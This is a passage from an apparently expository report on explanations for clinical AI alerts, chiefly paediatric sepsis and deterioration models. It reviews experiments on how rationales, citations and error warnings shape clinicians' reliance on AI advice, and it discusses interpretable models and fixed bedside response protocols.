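*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested written rationales with the four-way design, but with members of the public rather than clinicians. The 240 participants, recruited in Germany and Austria, had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each judged whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right for 75% of the cars. Half also saw the model's written rationales.

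| | No written reasons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The increase in following correct advice was statistically significant, but the small fall in overriding wrong advice was not. The reasons improved overall accuracy because three-quarters of the advice was correct, but they did not help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. Anyone who followed all the advice would have scored 75%, compared with 66.9% for the best-performing group.

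The experiment also tested a display that resembles attribution by data source. Alongside the overall advice, some participants saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the car's specifications. These verdicts raised the share who followed correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but cut the share who overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes were significant. Participants treated agreement between the two sources as proof. When the sources disagreed, seeing the conflict did not change their decisions.

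The test was harsh in one respect, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the sources agreed, and participants could not have known this. In the intensive-care system that combines notes and vital signs, agreement between the sources did carry information about the risk of death. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a label such as "notes and vital signs disagree" will make staff more careful on its own.

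Citations produced a similar pattern among doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the model's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

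With the model's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their opinions of the citations were closely related to whether they corrected an answer or made it wrong.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
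| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought the citations supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they did not. The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so these figures show only an association. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, although they were told to judge the two separately. The numbers for wrong answers are also small, and the combined rate of 35% has an interval from 17% to 53%.

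When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for the model's answer, the model was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. A physician who follows supported answers will therefore do well on average, but will be least protected when a wrong answer comes with a convincing source. All the answers came with citations, so the study cannot show how physicians would have treated the same answers without them.

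Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that developers should not ask models to give users reasons for their outputs at all. They focus mainly on chain of thought, the step-by-step text that some language models produce before an answer. This text may not describe how the model reached the answer, but people can defer to it because it resembles human reasoning. They also cite evidence that explanations with random content can increase trust. The paper reports no new experiment, and the shuffled insulin explanations suggest that clinicians sometimes notice bad content. But the used-car and dermatology results support the paper's central concern that reasons can persuade people without making errors easier to see.

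### What differed in the studies that found a benefit

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

Two of the five studies that found an improvement in average performance also found that explanations made clinicians accept wrong advice more often. Their overall gains must have come from cases in which the advice was right. In another of the five, performance improved while trust in the AI fell, which could happen if explanations made clinicians more selective. The review also describes two studies in which explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust or understanding, which is desirable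 if it leads them to reject the advice.

Whether clinicians can use an explanation may depend on their expertise. In one study in the review, only experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain. In the insulin experiment, by contrast, junior clinicians gained the most from good explanations, but shuffled ones also hurt them the most.

A study can also find a benefit because it includes no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a pilot in which all the diagnostic advice was correct, and lists this among its limitations. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the advice will improve their accuracy, including a persuasive but false explanation.

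The type of explanation also seems to matter. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed imaging studies, and several that used similar past cases or named clinical concepts found improvements in both opinions and measured performance. Studies of attribution maps showed this less clearly. One plausible reason is that a doctor can compare a past case or a named concept with the patient, while a bright patch on an attribution map gives the doctor little to check. Mishra and colleagues likewise cite research in which people's reliance on advice depended more on whether they could verify it than on whether it came with an explanation.

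*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review of 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of those 53, 38 reported benefits such as better understanding or accuracy, and 22 reported that some formats increased mental workload or over-reliance, so at least seven reported both. Most of the 140 studies measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

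### From written cases to live alerts for children

None of these experiments tested a live alert about a child. The Toronto interviews used a fictional infant and did not measure an error rate. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and only three concerned triage or risk assessment. Most involved interpreting images.

Studies that use written cases probably underestimate one benefit of attribution, which is that it can prompt a clinician to recheck a measurement. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* notes that clinicians could not examine its simulated patients or observe signs of distress. The best use of an attribution for Hanna is to prompt the nurse to repeat a pulse taken while Hanna was screaming. A participant with a written case cannot do that, so even a perfect explanation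 cannot help in this way.

In other respects, written cases probably make explanations look better than they would in practice. Participants usually have time to read, while a sepsis alert interrupts a nurse who is looking after several children. Participants may also know that researchers are watching, and they have not spent months dismissing wrong alerts. The model's advice was wrong for 12% of the neurosurgeons' scans, 25% of the used cars and a third of the simulated intensive care patients, whereas about 95% of flags are wrong in the sepsis illustration. A nurse therefore starts with much more doubt, and an explanation that encourages agreement could lead to many more unnecessary tests.

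None of the experiments varied how widely the credit was spread or told participants how much of it a list covered, so they give no direct evidence about non-localising attributions. A diffuse list may not be harmless in the way the implausible features in the dosing experiment were, because it can still look convincing. Hanna's top-five list, which includes a premature birth and a high temperature, looks quite convincing even though it holds only 10% of the credit.

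A children's hospital could test this in a simulation by showing nurses correct and wrong flags with the score alone, with a top-five list, or with the same list and a statement of its coverage. Some of the wrong flags should result from a faulty reading that the nurse can find by measuring again. In the others, every reading should be right but the child does not have sepsis. An attribution can help only with the first kind, so averaging the results over both would again hide where the display helps.

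Before recruiting anyone, the hospital can check whether the explanations differ between right and wrong flags. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends comparing the main contributors to a model's correct and incorrect predictions, and warns that they may overlap. If the same five features rank highest equally often, and with similar values, in right and wrong flags, no nurse could use them to tell the flags apart, however clearly the screen presents them.

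A randomised trial with live alerts would need a great many children, mainly because correct flags are so rare. A standard formula gives the number of decisions each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change from one proportion, p₁, to another, p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If explanations raised the share of wrong flags that staff correctly dismiss from 40% to 50%, a trial would need about 384 wrong flags in each group to detect the change. The model in the sepsis illustration would produce that many in about 7,700 visits. But the trial must also check that staff do not start dismissing correct flags. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of correct flags that staff act on takes about 290 correct flags in each group. The model produces only 272 in 100,000 visits, so each group would need about 107,000 visits, and more if the same nurses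 respond to many of the flags. The two emergency departments that use the commercial sepsis model recorded 331,061 visits after its introduction, so a trial of this size is possible for a large health system but not for most single hospitals.

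## What to use when no short explanation exists

If attributions stay diffuse even after developers group the features, no display can turn them into a short reason for a flag. The hospital can switch to a more readable model, show clinicians something other than reasons, reword the alert, or decide in advance how staff will respond to it.

### A model built from criteria staff already use

Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio, already had a programme in which certain warning signs prompted staff to review a child. Its Deterioration Risk Index combines those signs with other data and gives each a weight. *The Deterioration Risk Index* (2023) describes three logistic regressions, one each for children with heart defects, children with cancer and everyone else. The candidate features included the existing warning signs, vital signs, nursing assessments, diagnoses and laboratory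 results. The developers penalised the absolute values of the weights, which leaves many features out.

In the Children's Hospital Association's *A New Machine-Learning Tool Reduces Deterioration in Patients*, Tyler Gorham, a data scientist on the project, says that using familiar criteria helped clinicians trust the index. Clinicians can also see why an alarm went off.

On past admissions, the index caught 53% of deterioration events, compared with 22% for the old programme. It caught 73% in the heart group and 81% in the cancer group, so it must have caught fewer than 53% in the remaining children. It raised 121 alarms for each event it detected, down from 276, so almost all the alarms were still false, even though clinicians could read the reasons for them.

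The hospital then tried the index on its cardiology and hospital medicine units. Over 18 months there were 3 deterioration events, against 13.1 expected from earlier years. If 13.1 was the right expectation, chance would produce 3 or fewer events only about once in a thousand times. But the pilot had no control group, and it began in early 2021, when the pandemic may have changed which children were in hospital. The team also visited the units and ran simulations, which could have made staff more alert. Nobody compared the index with and without its visible reasons, so the pilot is evidence only for the combination of index, reasons, visits and simulations.

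### Separating lasting risk from new changes

A short list of reasons is of little use if the reasons never change. Masino, Harris and Grundmeier (2020), in *Prediction Explanations May Improve NICU Sepsis Prediction Models*, applied SHAP to a sepsis model for a neonatal intensive care unit. The model used vital signs and laboratory values, but the most informative features were the infant's age and whether the infant had a central line. A nurse responding to an alert already knows both. The researchers suggested prioritising features that change over time.

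Cao, Masino and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning prediction models with clinical information needs*, tried this after interviews with doctors and nurses. One model used 28 features to estimate which infants might become infected, and was trained on data from 12 hours before staff suspected sepsis. A second model used only 14 features that change quickly, such as vital signs, to judge whether an infant was infected now. The system raised a flag only if both models did. For comparison, the researchers trained a single model on all 28 features. The table gives results one hour before staff recognised a possible infection.

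| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages, gradient boosting | 72% | 84% |
| Single model, gradient boosting | 77% | 83% |
| Two stages, logistic regression | 65% | 82% |
| Single model, logistic regression | 76% | 80% |

With gradient boosting, the two-stage version missed five more of every 100 infants with sepsis, and Cao and colleagues judged its sensitivity too low for clinical use. Some of the loss comes from requiring both models to agree, because the researchers set the two thresholds separately. They also used about equal numbers of infants with and without sepsis, so the figures do not show how many false alarms either version would raise on a real unit.

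The second model's explanations matched what a nurse would want to know. Its leading features were a high temperature, a high concentration of inspired oxygen and low blood pressure. The single model's leading features mixed temperature and oxygen with the central line, age and mechanical ventilation. Cao and colleagues recommend looking for ways to meet both needs with a single model. A developer could, for example, keep the single model and split its attribution into "lasting risk" and "recent change", which would not reduce its accuracy.

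### Additive models and short scores

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values on the log-odds scale. A recent version, the explainable boosting machine, also allows effects for pairs of features. *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* gives the formula, which for a yes/no outcome is

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

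Here β₀ is a constant, fᵢ is the curve for feature i, and fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of features i and j. To find what Hanna's heart rate contributed on its own, the software reads the height of the heart-rate curve at 158. It needs no sampling or replacement values, because the curves are the model. Developers can also inspect a curve before the model goes live and, as *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* points out, edit it. They would notice a temperature curve that starts to fall above 38.5 °C, like model B's in the earlier example, and could decide whether to keep it.

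However, an additive model with 4,000 curves can spread the credit for a prediction as thinly as any other model, so a short explanation also requires few features. The FEAST Paediatric Emergency Triage score, for severely ill children in Africa, has eight: temperature, heart rate, capillary refill, consciousness, severe pallor, respiratory distress, crackles in the lungs and a weak pulse. It runs from 0 to 10, and a nurse can work it out at the bedside. According to *Predicting mortality in sick African children*, its AUROC for death was 0.82 in the 3,170 trial patients used to develop it and 0.77 in admissions to a Kenyan hospital.

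Researchers have to train large and small models on the same children to find out how using fewer features affects performance. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* for P-WIN, the 550-variable model that later went through a silent trial in Philadelphia. They tested how well four versions predicted critical events 12 hours and 2 hours ahead in 6,929 later admissions.

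| Variables | AUROC, 12 hours | AUPRC, 12 hours | AUROC, 2 hours | AUPRC, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 42 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would score about 0.07 here, because 7% of the test cases had an event. At 12 hours, going from 550 variables to 12 lowers AUROC by 0.06 and AUPRC by 0.16. The drop in AUPRC is closer to what staff would experience as extra wrong alerts. Most of the loss comes from the first cut, from 550 variables to 42.

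Some of the lost accuracy may have been of little use to clinicians. Most of the 550 variables concern medication, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that features staff initiate may reflect concern the staff already had. The researchers ranked each variable separately by how much information it carried about the outcome. This can select several variables with overlapping information, so a better selection might lose less accuracy.

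The silent trial found no significant difference between the full model and any of the smaller ones, but with only 99 events it could easily have missed a gap of several percentage points. Tweedy and colleagues also compared explanations for one patient. Pulse, respiratory rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation ranked high in the full model's explanation, but all three smaller models lacked these measurements, which are the ones a nurse can most easily repeat. A team that wants a short model for the bedside should therefore start from measurements staff can check, then test how much accuracy the model loses.

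The loss was much smaller on the Philadelphia wards, where Shi and colleagues' 190-feature regression came within 0.005 of the best model's AUROC. They did not try a version with only tens of features. A model with very few features can still predict better than any single measurement. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.803 for a model that predicts death among children with sepsis from seven blood-test features, compared with 0.717 for the best single feature, a measure of clotting. The studies cover different outcomes and different children, so a hospital has to repeat the comparison on its own records.

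### Information about reliability

A hospital that keeps its large model can tell clinicians how far to trust it. The most direct information is the model's local record, which clinicians in the Toronto interviews wanted to see. An alert could include the line "Of the last 200 children flagged in this department, 9 had sepsis." That is 4.5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%. If 40 of the 200 were infants and 2 of those had sepsis, the rate for infants would be 5%, with an interval of about 1% to 17%. Records for narrower groups are more relevant to the child but much less precise.

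Differences in a model's performance between patient groups can be large enough to matter. In the silent trial, P-WIN caught 73% of events overall but 80% of those at least 16 hours after arrival, so it caught a smaller share of earlier events. It caught 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but a hospital should keep tracking both rates until it has enough data to tell.

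A display can also show how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose 25 retrained versions of the model put Hanna's risk anywhere from 1% to 9%. The threshold of 2% falls inside that range, so whether she is flagged depends partly on which version the hospital uses. Even a narrow range would not mean that Hanna has sepsis, because most children with a correct estimate of 4% do not.

Another option is a notice that a child is unlike the patients in the training data. Sometimes a simple rule can identify such a child. P-WIN's developers did not train it on patients from the cardiac intensive care unit and do not know how well it works there. The Deterioration Risk Index's developers left out children who had spent part of their stay in neonatal intensive care. Software could display a notice for children in either group, but neither team reports testing whether one would change what clinicians do.

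*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with less obvious weak spots. The system advises on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It finds the 100 most similar past episodes, sorts them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. In records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the clinicians' actual decisions. The advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments varied widely. Software can detect both situations before it gives advice, and the researchers propose labelling such cases, but they have not tested the labels.

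Clinicians could also look at similar cases directly. A screen might show that 4 of the 100 children whose records most resemble Hanna's had sepsis, and let the doctor open those records. With 3,000 features, though, which children count as similar depends heavily on how the software measures the distance between records.

There is little evidence that this kind of information helps clinicians catch errors. Similar past cases did well in some imaging studies, but the doctors in the simulated intensive care ward rated them poorly. Strong and colleagues counted displays of uncertainty together with explanations, so their review does not isolate the effect of either. Researchers have tested a stated error rate more directly, though not on clinicians.

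### Warnings about error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students and online volunteers to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells, a task people do well without help. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same kind. In the first experiment, some participants read beforehand that 20% of the advice was wrong, others read that 80% was correct, and the rest read nothing about accuracy. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the ten samples while the AI was advising them.

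| Experiment | No warning | Warning or accuracy figure | No AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 29% | 13% if told "20% wrong", 20% if told "80% correct" | not tested |
| 2 (198 volunteers) | about 30% | about 17% | not tested |
| 3 (243 volunteers) | 35% | 32% | 4% |

In the first experiment, the only significant difference was between "20% wrong" and no information, and only in the second half of the advised samples. The general warning worked in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third, where even warned participants made eight times as many mistakes on these samples as people without AI. The warning did help after the AI was switched off, when unwarned participants made the AI's mistake on 24% of such samples, warned participants on 15%, and those who had never had its advice on 6%.

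A warning on a sepsis alert would have to serve a different purpose. The simulated AI was usually right, so any extra doubt was likely to be useful, whereas about 95% of flags in the earlier illustration are wrong. "95% of these alerts are wrong" would be accurate but might encourage staff to dismiss the remaining 5%. "About 1 in 20 children with this alert has sepsis" gives the same figure and sounds more like a reason to look at the child. Nobody has compared these two sentences on real alerts.

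### Describing a risk or recommending an action

An alert can describe a risk, as Hanna's does, or tell staff what to do. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested the difference with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about men in mental health emergencies. They had to send medical help, or the police if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion, and trained one version of the AI to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

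Without AI advice, participants treated the groups alike. When clinicians received instructions from the biased AI, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, neither difference was significant.

The milder wording also made good advice less effective. When the unbiased AI recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so rose by a factor of 2.74, compared with 1.57 for a descriptive flag. A hospital that adopts descriptive alerts to limit the harm from wrong flags may lose some of the benefit of correct ones. Choosing between police and medical help also differs from making a decision about sepsis, so these results may not carry over.

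Sivaraman and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a study of 228 American critical care physicians, who chose treatments for up to six complex sepsis cases. The cases came from the adult intensive-care database MIMIC-IV, and five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. One group of physicians saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Every physician also handled one case without advice.

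| Advice shown | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation led to significantly better choices than the options to avoid. No type of advice was significantly better or worse than none, although the single recommendation came close. Physicians did well with it despite its poor quality because many adjusted it. When the advice was poor, they often picked a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluids with a different decision about blood-pressure drugs, and those choices were much more likely to be among the best. But they still chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was about as large for poor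 advice as for good.

The two experiments' results may differ because physicians could adjust a dose, while participants choosing between the police and an ambulance had no option in between. Simplicity may also matter, since some physicians found several conflicting options frustrating, whereas the flag for violence was a single short message. This suggests that a sepsis alert should state one risk and allow a range of responses, from rechecking vital signs to giving antibiotics immediately.

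### A fixed response to every flag

If a nurse has to decide from the screen whether a flag deserves attention, the child's safety depends on how well the screen explains it. A hospital can avoid this dependence by requiring the same first steps after every flag. Nationwide Children's *Using Machine Learning in the Electronic Medical Record to Save Lives* (2023) describes the steps that follow a flag from the Deterioration Risk Index. Staff assess the child and huddle with the bedside team within 30 minutes, then act to reduce the risk and agree on a plan for escalating care. Staff already knew these steps from the old programme.

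For Hanna, the nurse could first repeat her pulse once she is calm, check her skin and capillary refill, ask her father what has changed, and confirm that her recorded weight and latest results are right. None of these checks requires an attribution. The nurse might use one to decide to start with the pulse, but a misleading one cannot make her skip the skin check, because she does every check anyway.

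The earlier illustration had 272 correct and 4,983 wrong flags. If clinicians reviewed the flagged children at the bedside, recognising 90% of those with sepsis and clearing 80% of the others, about 245 correct and 997 wrong flags would remain. The positive predictive value would rise from 5% to 20%. The clinicians would also wrongly clear about 27 children with sepsis, so the response to a flag should include a time for checking again.

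At 121 alarms per detected event, holding a ten-minute huddle for each alarm would take about 20 hours of staff time per event for everyone involved. Mehta and colleagues estimate that P-WIN would raise about 10 alerts per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit to catch 80% of events. Tweedy and colleagues suggest interrupting staff only for the highest scores, and showing lower ones on a display or discussing them at routine huddles.

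Staff also need a way to start the same review without a flag. P-WIN missed two of the ten cardiac arrests in its silent trial, but the older rule-based tool or the staff's own huddles had warned of both.

### Whether good validation is enough

A hospital with a fixed response might decide that it does not need explanations. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, without knowing exactly how, and a hospital could justify using a model in the same way. Clinicians' own judgement also misses many children who deteriorate. On the Philadelphia wards, staff kept a list of "watchers", children they thought might get worse. The list included only 19.7% of the children who went on to have a critical deterioration, and 26.1% of the children on it did deteriorate. At the same positive predictive value, Shi and colleagues' best model was 4.5 times as sensitive on past data. A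 hospital that rejected this model because its credit is spread over 587 features would give up many early warnings.

The main objection is that validation describes a model's performance over thousands of flags, while the nurse has to judge one. An average can hide cases where a model does badly, as it did for the complex sepsis patients. Knowing the average also doesn't tell the nurse which flags are wrong. In the first tissue-sample experiment, participants who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that 22% of the advice was wrong, close to the true 17%. They still followed the wrong advice more often than participants who had read that 20% of it was wrong.

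This objection is correct, but it also applies to attributions, which cannot distinguish children with identical records. A bedside review can, because it adds information the record lacks. For a model that spreads credit across many features, a well-validated score and a required review are therefore safer than a list of five features that together account for a tenth of the credit.

The validation has to test how staff use the model as well as the model itself. Testing the sepsis treatment advice alone would have badly underestimated the quality of physicians' choices after seeing it. The validation also has to use the hospital's own patients and threshold, since the vendor's sepsis model performed worse in use than the vendor had reported. The Deterioration Risk Index pilot tested a model and a response together in children, but it had no control group.
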